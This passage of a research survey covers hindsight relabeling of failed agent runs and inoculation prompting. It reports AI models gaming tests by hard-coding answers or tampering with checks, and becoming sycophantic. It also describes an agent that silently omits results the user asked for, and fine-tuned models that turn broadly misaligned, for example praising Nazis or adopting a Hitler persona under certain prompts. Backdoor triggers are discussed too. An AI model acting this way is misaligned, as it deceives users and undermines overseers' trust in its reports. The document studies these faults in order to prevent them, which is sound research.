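One run began with a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had vegan menus and was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. The agent found no such restaurant, but found a highly rated Italian one with a vegan menu. The hindsight instruction is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant in the city with a vegan menu and give its rating and opening hours.

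For DPO, Ding pairs the same run with both requests. Let r(g, τ) be the increase in the log-probability of run τ under request g since training began. The loss is

L = −w · log σ(β · [r(g′, τ) − r(g, τ)])

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, w is the weight from the first stage, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the run becomes more likely under the hindsight instruction than under the original one. Like Hindsight instruction Replay, this compares two instructions for one output.

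### How much the new requests add

Ding tested AgentHER on WebArena, which has tasks on sites modeled on real types of website, and on ToolBench, where agents call online services. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the runs, including 500 successes and 3,000 failures on WebArena. AgentHER accepted 71.5% of those failures and 75.5% of 5,000 failures on ToolBench. Relabeling the WebArena runs took 26 minutes and cost $2.98 after discounts for batch processing and repeated prompts.

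The table compares models trained only on the successes with models that also learned from relabeled failures. Scores are percentages of test tasks.

| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
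| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

The gains range from 7.6 to 11.4 points. None of the WebArena test tasks appeared in the training runs. When Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B only on WebArena data and tested it on ToolBench, AgentHER still led by 9.5 points, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to use particular websites.

Ablations with Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena help explain the gain. Without DPO, the score fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. When Ding attached random requests to the runs, it fell to 20.4%, still 2.6 points above training on successes alone. So 6.1 of the 8.7 points gained over that baseline depended on requests that fit the runs, and the rest must have another source, such as more practice with the format of agent tasks. Keeping the original requests and adding a note that the runs had failed did worse than training on successes alone.

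The type of failure also mattered. Incomplete runs and violated constraints together made up 63% of the WebArena failures and produced the largest gains, about 10 to 11 points, while tool errors added only 2. AgentHER accepted only 21.5% of the runs that repeated one action three times or more.

Repeating the process brought smaller gains. After the first round, Ding collected new failures from the trained model, relabeled them and trained again. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%. As the agent improved, the share of its failures that AgentHER accepted fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

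Ding also checked for drift toward common tasks. The relabeled requests covered 14 of 18 groups of similar tasks, while the successes covered 11. The wider coverage is encouraging, but there were over four times as many relabeled requests as successes, so they would probably cover more groups anyway. The count also doesn't show whether the requests were easier. The restaurant request became easier when it lost the requirements that the agent had failed to meet, despite the instruction to match the original's complexity.

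### Checking the labels

The second judge comes from a different model family because two calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Three doctoral students rated a sample of pairs without seeing the original requests. The table shows the results for WebArena.

| Check on new requests | Pairs rated valid | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 94.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B twice | 95.6% | 26.0% |
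| GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B | 97.1% | 26.5% |

On ToolBench, the raters accepted 96.0% of the pairs that had passed both models. The differences between the checks are small. In the WebArena sample, 97.1% means four invalid pairs out of 137, and 94.1% means ten out of 169. Removing the confidence filter had a much clearer effect, raising the share of invalid pairs to 15% and lowering the success rate to 22.3%. The filter also discarded good data, since the raters considered 12 of 31 rejected pairs valid.

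If no attempt passes both models, the published procedure can accept a request that only the first model has approved, at a slightly lower confidence. Even when a label is true, the agent can be rewarded for luck, as when a supplier cuts its price during the run.

One of Ding's own examples shows a more serious problem. A user asked for a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in the past 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, then applied a filter that kept the eight recently updated ones and dropped the three that the user presumably wanted. It reported eight open issues, all recent, and no old ones.

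AgentHER replaced the request with one for all of the user's open issues, with labels and dates, and both judge models accepted it. The page that the agent opened contains all this information, but the agent filters out three issues and answers about only eight. Training on this pair therefore teaches the agent to leave out part of what the user asked for. The judges evidently based their verdict on the information in the run and overlooked the final answer. If the human raters did the same with other pairs, the 97.1% figure is too high.

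### Reasoning that still serves the old goal

The issue tracker example also shows why changing only the request may not be enough. The filter and the answer make sense for a search for old issues, and so would any written reasoning about them. AgentHER reconstructs the agent's reasoning from the run but does not adapt it to the new request. Its severity filter discards contradictory reasoning, but a thought can be coherent and still concern the wrong goal. HSL avoids this problem because its runs contain only actions and observations.

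Relabeling can also produce training data for web agents on an unfamiliar website, without starting from a failed request. Tasks that a language model invents from the site's home page are often impossible, such as deleting a post that the user has no right to delete. In *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores the website first, then a separate prompt has the same model write an instruction for what the agent did. Every four steps, the model tries to describe the run so far as a meaningful task, and exploration stops if it can't.

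An exploring agent has no fixed goal, so its actions may be poor examples of how to follow the instruction that the model writes afterwards. NNetNav therefore asks the model what to do in each recorded situation under the new instruction. The answer normally includes a thought and an action, so this replaces outdated reasoning as well as detours. NNetNav doesn't carry out the new actions, so the next recorded page still follows from the old one. Training on 4,695 of these examples from WebArena's websites raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on that benchmark from 1.0% to 16.3%. Training on 5,577 examples from live websites raised its success rate on WebVoyager, which also uses live sites, from 4.4% to 35.2%. A model trained on both sets did slightly worse, with 14.9% on WebArena and 34.1% on WebVoyager.

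*OS-Genesis* (2024) describes a single recorded action, such as opening a menu, and writes a larger task that might include it, such as changing an application's settings. An agent must then attempt that task, which may be impossible. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) revises the task during the attempt when it conflicts with what the agent finds. The early steps may have been aimed at the original task, so a language model reads the finished run and deletes unnecessary steps, reorders independent ones, or discards the run.

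In *SynWeaver*, Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) edit the task, the steps and the written reasoning together. They argue that changing only the task to match a run can produce requests that read like step-by-step procedures, which real users seldom write. For example, if an agent searches for a product review that doesn't exist, SynWeaver can change the task, delete the failed search, and rewrite any reasoning that depended on it. A later check repairs or discards runs that still contain repeated actions or lack a proper ending.

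With SynWeaver's data, an eight-billion-parameter model completed 19.9% of 226 WebArena tasks, compared with 16.8% for SynthAgent and 14.2% for NNetNav. Editing tasks and runs separately lowered SynWeaver's score to 15.0%, a difference of about 11 tasks, but the test did not isolate the effect of rewriting the reasoning. Rewriting also risks giving the agent a thought it had no basis for at the time, because the editor knows what happened later.

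### Rewriting the run, or running it again

A language model can also use a failed run to work out how the agent could have reached a goal it never achieved. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ECHO that does this. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid of rooms fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. ECHO writes a short plan for fetching the star and stores it as text for later attempts, without changing the model's weights.

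Such a plan contains no detours, but it is a prediction, whereas ordinary relabeling uses what actually happened. In a test of 40 plans, agents given the plans reached the goal 34 times. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps, and the other four from the agent not following the plan. When ECHO has two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one, so a short but wrong plan could block better ones, though Hu and colleagues say this is very rare.

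In the grid, ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than an agent without memory. On questions that required information from several simulated colleagues, it saved about 1.6 messages per question, but a simpler method that stores general reflections was slightly more accurate. Ding also adapted ECHO to produce training data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.6% on WebArena after training on this data, compared with 26.5% with AgentHER, and Ding suggests that rewriting runs can amplify reasoning errors. However, ECHO was designed for memory, so this comparison does not test the original method.

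In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) use a language model to summarize a failed run and write a task that the agent's behavior would have solved. They check this new task by having the agent attempt it from the start, and about half of the original failures become successes. The agent produces new actions and reasoning in the second run, so nothing in it refers to the old goal.

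BREW turns the runs into written recipes that the agent can look up later. The label affects what each recipe contains because the model that extracts the lessons records what went wrong in a failed run, but records what to do when similar behavior succeeds at the new task. Relabeling raised success from 56.8% to 61.7% on a set of computer tasks, from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer service tasks, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. Building the recipe collection with relabeling took about 40% more model calls. Some of the improvement may come from the additional runs, because the researchers did not compare relabeling with the same number of extra attempts at the original tasks.

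## Rewriting a request so that it asks for the fault in the answer

Hindsight relabeling normally makes a model more likely to repeat an output when somebody asks for it, but developers can also use it to try to make a fault less common when nobody asks for it. If the outputs in a training set share a fault, developers can rewrite the instructions to ask for that fault, train on the new pairs, and then use the model with ordinary instructions. HIR also rewrites instructions to ask for a wrong answer, but it does this so that the model can learn from failures.

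### Insecure code for a security class

Evidence that this could work came from a control experiment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding tasks where every answer contained insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned after this fine-tuning.

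The original study included two control datasets.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same insecure code | No |
| Secure | The same help as in the insecure dataset | Secure code | No |

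The insecure and educational datasets contain identical answers, so the difference in behavior must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant a reason other than malice to write the code. Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, training seven models on the educational data and seven on secure code. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions.

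### Asking for the hack that the code contains

In October 2025, two teams independently published inoculation prompting, a training method based on this idea. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs (x, y) whose outputs y show both a useful skill and a fault. It changes the instruction x to x′, which asks for the fault, and fine-tunes the model on (x′, y).

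Their main experiment concerns reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. Each Python problem came with a test case, and each training answer passed that test by hard-coding the expected result. The table shows an invented example.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. Test case: 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 6. | The same, plus a request for code that passes this test case but fails on other inputs |
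| Output | A function that returns 6 for every list | The same function |
| Lesson | Fake the solution when asked for a real one | Fake the solution when asked for a fake one |

The researchers trained Qwen2-7B entirely on such hacks and then tested it with ordinary instructions. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones. Inoculated models wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than a model trained with the original instructions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training, although the training set contained no correct solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Asking for a general solution only at test time, with the training data unchanged, worked less well than any of the four prompts.

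The team also added instructions unrelated to hacking, such as a ban on writing C#. These gave much less protection, so using different prompts in training and testing does not fully explain the benefit.

Three other experiments tested different faults.

| Model and data | Wanted skill | Fault | Added request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews | Predicting the reviewer's rating | Predicting a higher rating whenever a review mentions ambiance | Rate reviews about ambiance higher | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the fault |
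| Gemma 2B, greatest common divisors | Solving the problem | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly worse mathematics |
| Qwen2-7B, replies on Reddit | Being persuasive | Harassment | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five prompts, and slightly more persuasive replies |

In the restaurant data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Telling the model that reviews about ambiance had higher ratings protected it much more than telling it the same about food or shoe size.

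The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the divisor experiment, telling the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if the user were right greatly reduced the effect. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also questions what the model learns from such training, because inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction on a version of the divisor test rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. Rewriting the request can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but it does not show the model how to find and explain a user's mistake.

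Wichers and colleagues add the same request to every example, so inoculation prompting, unlike HIR, does not need a label for each output. Some requests may therefore ask for a fault that the output does not contain. To test whether this does harm, they applied the method to data without the fault. They found no significant loss in the skills being trained, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

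### Capital letters without Spanish

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show more directly how the instruction determines what a model learns. They rewrote the answers to a set of mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests.

The researchers then added a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message, to every training example. They used the same training answers each time and tested the model without the system prompt. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitalization instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitalized text.

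Inoculation also works when the two traits appear in different examples. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained on them answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French.

They next tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes in art, music and literature. One answer in the last dataset names out-of-tune recorder solos as a favorite kind of music. The same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from all three.

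The prompt does not literally describe the output here, because a taste for bad recorder music is not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on such answers still pushes the model toward a malicious character, and that the prompt accounts for this push. The prompt affected only what it named, so models inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without being asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strongly worded inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% of answers to 0.2–0.3%. Placebo prompts, which contained no request for the bad behavior, reduced it less.

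Tan and colleagues also tested a defense against backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the user's message causes bad behavior. They combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the request, and 6,000 examples of secure code with no trigger. A system prompt told the model to be malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment at test time, even though the prompt did not identify the trigger and the researchers did not mark which examples were poisoned. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

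### Which requests protect best

Inoculation probably works because the prompt already makes the fault likely, so training has less to change in the model's default behavior. Suppose a model gives a hard-coded solution a probability of 1% under an ordinary instruction and 60% under a request for a hack. The supervised loss, −log P, is 4.6 under the ordinary instruction but only 0.5 under the request, so training does not have to raise the probability of hacking nearly as much. The model can still learn whatever the request does not already make likely, such as Python syntax. Measurements by Tan and colleagues fit this account. When they inoculated against Spanish, capitalized English answers quickly became very probable under a neutral prompt, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon leveled off.

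If this explanation is right, a prompt that brings out the fault more strongly before training should give better protection. Wichers and colleagues tested this across all their prompts, including neutral and unrelated ones. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking with the model Mixtral. Developers can therefore compare prompts before training, although Anthropic warns in a summary of the paper that the correlation is noisy.

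There were exceptions in both directions. Three prompts elicited a lot of sycophancy but gave little protection against it. With Qwen2-7B, no inoculation prompt elicited any hacking before training, yet all of them helped. This model had not yet been trained to follow instructions and may have learned to during the same fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt's effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. They first trained a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers. Adding "You are Bob" during this fine-tuning reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. Adding "You are Alice" reduced capitalization, but less than an explicit instruction to write in capitals did.

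### Asking for the fault during reinforcement learning

Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in November 2025. In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to hack their training tasks also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that presented hacking as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75–90%. Ordinary safety training afterwards was less reliable, removing the misalignment in chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Anthropic said it had started using inoculation prompting to train its production Claude models.

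Strictly speaking, this is not hindsight relabeling, because the model has the same prompt when it produces an output and when it trains on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the hindsight version. They rewrote the prompts of finished runs to permit hacking and fine-tuned a model on the result, but it was still misaligned, especially in agent tasks. (A related method, recontextualization, deliberately uses different prompts for generation and training.)

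*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that inoculation can work well in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack under an inoculation prompt had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to get the same protection by first training models on synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The models expressed this belief, even in debates, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment. The statement that hacking is compatible with good behavior apparently has to appear in the prompt of the training example.

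In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models could pass a number puzzle by tampering with the test. They cheated almost every time during training with a prompt that encouraged this, but almost never without the prompt. However, a model that cheats in nearly every training attempt gets little practice at solving the puzzle honestly. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of shift toward unwanted strategies as a known drawback of inoculation during reinforcement learning.

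Prompts in reinforcement learning can be fairly general, but Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that supervised fine-tuning needs more specific ones, which developers can write only if they already know how the model will misbehave. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model itself produced the hack in response to the prompt, so the prompt was evidently enough to elicit it. When another model wrote the dataset, the prompt may not be enough to elicit the hack from the model being trained.

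### When the fault comes back

An inoculated model has still been trained to produce the fault, and a user can often bring it back by asking for it. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models were more likely to comply with such requests than models trained without inoculation. More seriously, the fault can also return when nobody asks for it.

Dubiński and colleagues found this even in the educational experiment. They put the standard questions inside a message about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The GPT-4.1 models trained on educational insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so under the ordinary prompt. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with both prompts. The effect was far weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

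A prompt can elicit misalignment even if it only slightly resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Unlike the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code, these models gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Tan and colleagues had already elicited misalignment with a short prompt about the security of the model's code, which their paper gives as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.

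The most extreme results come from a dataset with 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The questions for those 90 answers request an unusual format. Models trained on this data without inoculation said their name was Hitler in 31% of responses when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested in the same format without a system prompt, seven of the ten said they were Hitler in at most 1% of responses, and inoculation had no effect on one.

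The nine successfully inoculated models behaved very differently under other prompts:

- With the training prompt, they gave their name as Hitler almost every time, far more often than models without inoculation.
- With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never did, while others did in up to 90% of responses.
- With "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they still did so at substantial rates, although this is the opposite of the training prompt.

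A different inoculation prompt that asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given worked much better. It suppressed the behavior in every model, and only very similar prompts brought the behavior back. The team therefore presents its results as examples of what can happen, without predicting how often it will happen.

Having the model write its own training data reduced the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers from another model, it later gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself under that prompt, the figure was 11.6%, and the other test prompts brought back no misalignment. Including written reasoning also helped. With DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% in the original experiment, 6.3% in a new one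 with the reasoning removed from the data, and 3.1% with the reasoning included. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used both the model's own outputs and written reasoning, which may partly explain its better results.

To predict which prompts will bring a fault back, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activity just before it answers. A prompt was more likely to bring back the fault if it put the model in a state close to the one the training prompt produced. This closeness predicted the fault's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models, but the method could help developers choose which prompts to test.

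Another response is to make the training prompt impossible for users to type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English request with a new token. They train the token while the rest of the model stays fixed, use it for inoculation, and remove it before deployment. This did better than other inoculation methods and worked on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the method hides the harmful behavior behind inputs users cannot reach rather than deleting it.

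A new token does not prevent related English words from having an effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with several system prompts that contained a special quarantine token. The table shows the models' misalignment scores under ordinary prompts and under prompts with related cues.

| Cue in the test prompt | Questions similar to training | Other questions |
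|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |

### When the wanted behavior depends on the prompt too

Using the same prompt throughout training can also tie useful behavior to it. A model may learn to write in capitals only when the system prompt mentions Spanish, because it was never trained to write in capitals without that prompt. Tan and colleagues saw some sign of this in GPT-4.1, which learned capitalization less well when they inoculated against Spanish, though Qwen2.5-7B did not. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that in an experiment by Wichers and colleagues, inoculating against playfulness also reduced how much empathy the model learned.

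Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied this effect in seven experimental setups. Training with a fixed prompt, even one unrelated to the data, can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt made the wanted trait appear more often at test time, but also the unwanted one.

This makes earlier results harder to interpret. If a fault becomes rarer after inoculation, part of the reason may be that the test prompt differs from the training prompt, whatever the training prompt asked for. Comparing inoculation with unrelated prompts helps separate this effect from the effect of the request's meaning, which a comparison with ordinary training alone cannot do. Unrelated prompts did much worse in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, so the meaning of the request clearly mattered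 there.

### Putting the fault in a removable part

A prompt offers little protection if it cannot make the model show the fault. Riché and colleagues therefore replace it with an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the fault.
2. Attach it without allowing it to change, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows both the fault and the wanted trait.
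3. Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second one.

The model already shows the fault during the second step, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle, but here the instruction doesn't have to include a request for the fault.

One experiment trained a model on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by a different amount depending on its position in the word, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. The original model could not write in this cipher when asked, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in the training data was encoded. The adapters also worked better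 than prompts against hate speech, which the original model refused to write on request, and against sycophancy in a model that did not reliably follow instructions.

Riché and colleagues developed three versions, two of which use gates that learn to weaken the inoculation adapter at some points in the text. The table compares the three versions across nine setups. Preventative steering, another training method, adds a fixed signal for the fault to the model's internal activity and removes it before deployment.

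| Version | Suppression of the fault | Wanted trait | Fault under prompts that do not ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Strong | Weaker than with inoculation prompting | None found beyond the original model's |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than preventative steering | Similar to preventative steering | Weak in one of three setups |
| Gates on both adapters | Similar to preventative steering | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning | Clear in two of three setups, but weaker than with inoculation prompting |

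Preserving more of the wanted trait generally meant less protection. The confidence intervals were wide and results varied between setups, so it is uncertain how much the adapters improve on the best older methods. Developers also have to choose a version before training, when they can't reliably predict which will work best.

The method requires a separate dataset that demonstrates the fault, but this dataset does not have to match the real training data. Adapters trained on text from another source worked about as well as those trained on rewritten versions of the same examples. An adapter with random weights gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave less protection than one trained on the fault.

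Riché and colleagues looked for remaining triggers with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or reused its keywords. They also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model to find prompts that caused harmful behavior. The auditor found none that made models with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that none exist.

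### Leaving a few requests unchanged in spirit

Stratified inoculation prompting, a method from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, is for datasets where most outputs show both the wanted trait and the fault, but a few show only the wanted trait. The clean examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the fault, including some that forbid it. The rest get the inoculation prompt. The model is therefore trained to show the wanted trait under both kinds of prompt, but the fault only under the inoculation prompt.

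In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training data. Across six setups, this reduced the fault under prompts that did not ask for it and preserved more of the wanted trait on average than ordinary inoculation. It also reduced emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice.

When every example had the inoculation prompt, repeating the clean examples helped somewhat. Giving those clean examples ordinary prompts instead suppressed the fault more and preserved more of the wanted trait. The outputs and the amount of training were identical in both cases, so the prompts made the difference.

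Repeating a small clean set also worked surprisingly well. It kept leakage, meaning the fault's appearance under prompts that do not ask for it, about as low as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. Even a 1% clean set helped. Training only on the 5% clean subset preserved much less of the wanted trait, and training on it for longer preserved more of the trait but made the answers much worse.

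The method does not remove the fault, which still appears when a user asks for it. Average leakage also remained higher than in models trained entirely on clean examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested two ways to restrict access further:

- **Dilution:** They replaced up to half of the faulty outputs under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The fault then became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as one would expect from a model that imitates the frequencies in its data.
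- **A password:** They made the request for the fault apply only if a particular password was present, and trained the model on clean outputs when the password was wrong. The fault then appeared much less often without the correct password. A developer could remove that password from the messages of unauthorized users.

The main difficulty with stratified inoculation is finding examples that are reliably clean. When the researchers deliberately put faulty outputs among the clean ones, leakage rose substantially. Putting clean outputs among the inoculated examples had comparatively little effect, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. These errors were random, but a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle form of a fault, and the model would then learn to show that form under ordinary prompts.

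## Training on outputs that do not match their instruction

Hindsight relabeling and inoculation prompting both rewrite an instruction to match the output. Researchers can test whether this match matters by training on the same or similar outputs with instructions that fit them less well. For skills such as using a website, a poor fit seems to waste part of the data. A deliberate mismatch can reduce faults such as cheating on a test or make them worse, depending on the direction of the mismatch.

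### The same failed runs under three instructions

Ding also trained models on AgentHER's failed runs without relabeling them. One training set kept the original instructions, and another added a note that the attempt had failed. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the four models.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Original instruction | Original instruction and note | Hindsight instruction |
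|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 13.7 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | 8.2 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, ToolBench | 53.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolBench | 44.6 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 72.6 |

Across all four models and both benchmarks, adding the note raised the score by 0.4 to 0.8 points over the score with the original instruction, while AgentHER raised it by 12 to 18. Ding attributes the note's small gain to the fact that it still discards what the agent did well. In the purchasing example, the note would record that the run went wrong, but not that the agent read every price correctly.

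However, the last column differs from the others in other ways besides its instructions. AgentHER filtered the WebArena runs, whereas the version with the original instructions used all 3,000. AgentHER also added DPO and changed the mix of tasks. Its training data included successful runs, and the paper does not say whether the data for the other two versions did.

Two other results for Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Training only on runs above a confidence threshold, with their original instructions, raised the score from 13.9% to 16.9%. AgentHER with random instructions reached 20.4%. If that version kept the rest of the pipeline, about half of the 12.6-point gap between the original and hindsight instructions came from something other than matching the instruction to the run.

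### When marking failures helps

An earlier study found more benefit in training on failures labeled as such. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator, then trained smaller Llama 2 models on its attempts. They added a request for a correct solution to the successful attempts and a request for an incorrect one to the failures, much as in HIR. At test time they always asked for a correct solution. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The last two columns are for models whose training data included 10,000 failures.

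| Model and number of successful runs | Successes only | With unmarked failures | With marked failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion parameters, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13 billion parameters, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

Marking the failures added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. In the first row, the model gained 8.7 points over training on successes alone, 7.5 from adding the failures and 1.2 from marking them. The two studies therefore disagree more about the effect of the failed runs than about the effect of marking them. In most of these tests, adding failures worked better than training on successes alone, but Ding's models did worse with unrelabeled failures than with successes.

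One likely reason is that Wang's team trained on both successes and failures, so the marks could distinguish them, and the test prompt used the mark for success. If Ding's baseline contained only failures, every example carried the same note, so the note could not distinguish failures from successes.

The source of the failures also matters. GPT-3.5 was stronger than the Llama 2 models, so even its failed solutions could show useful reasoning. When Wang and colleagues instead used failures from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including the marked failures lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 52.7% with 2,000 successful runs, and from 64.2% to 58.0% with 5,000. Ding's runs also came from GPT-3.5, but two of the models that learned from them, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, were stronger.

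Marking a run as incorrect thus does not fully stop the model from repeating its faults when asked for a correct answer. The rate of faulty calculator calls also suggests this, as it was 3.6% after training on successes, 10.5% with unmarked failures and 7.9% with marked ones. Marking the failures prevented some of the bad habits, and the model still learned better reasoning from the failures.

The wording of the marks had almost no effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues swapped the two requests, so that successful runs came with a request for an incorrect solution, and tested the model with that same request. Accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 63.6% for the sensible wording and 64.0% for two random strings. With thousands of examples, a model can learn what a mark stands for even if its ordinary meaning is the opposite, but the mark must be consistently linked to the outputs. Shuffling the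 instructions destroys that link, which is why the robot that learned to close a microwave failed completely when trained with shuffled hindsight instructions.

The sensible wording scored 63.6% in this comparison but 64.6% in the table above. If the two figures come from the same setup, chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the benefit of marking. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, found a similar benefit with different training settings. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% with successes only, 54.9% with unmarked failures and 55.9% with marked ones. Chain of Hindsight, which puts a bad and a good answer in one example, scored 50.1%.

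### Generating under a strict prompt, training under a lenient one

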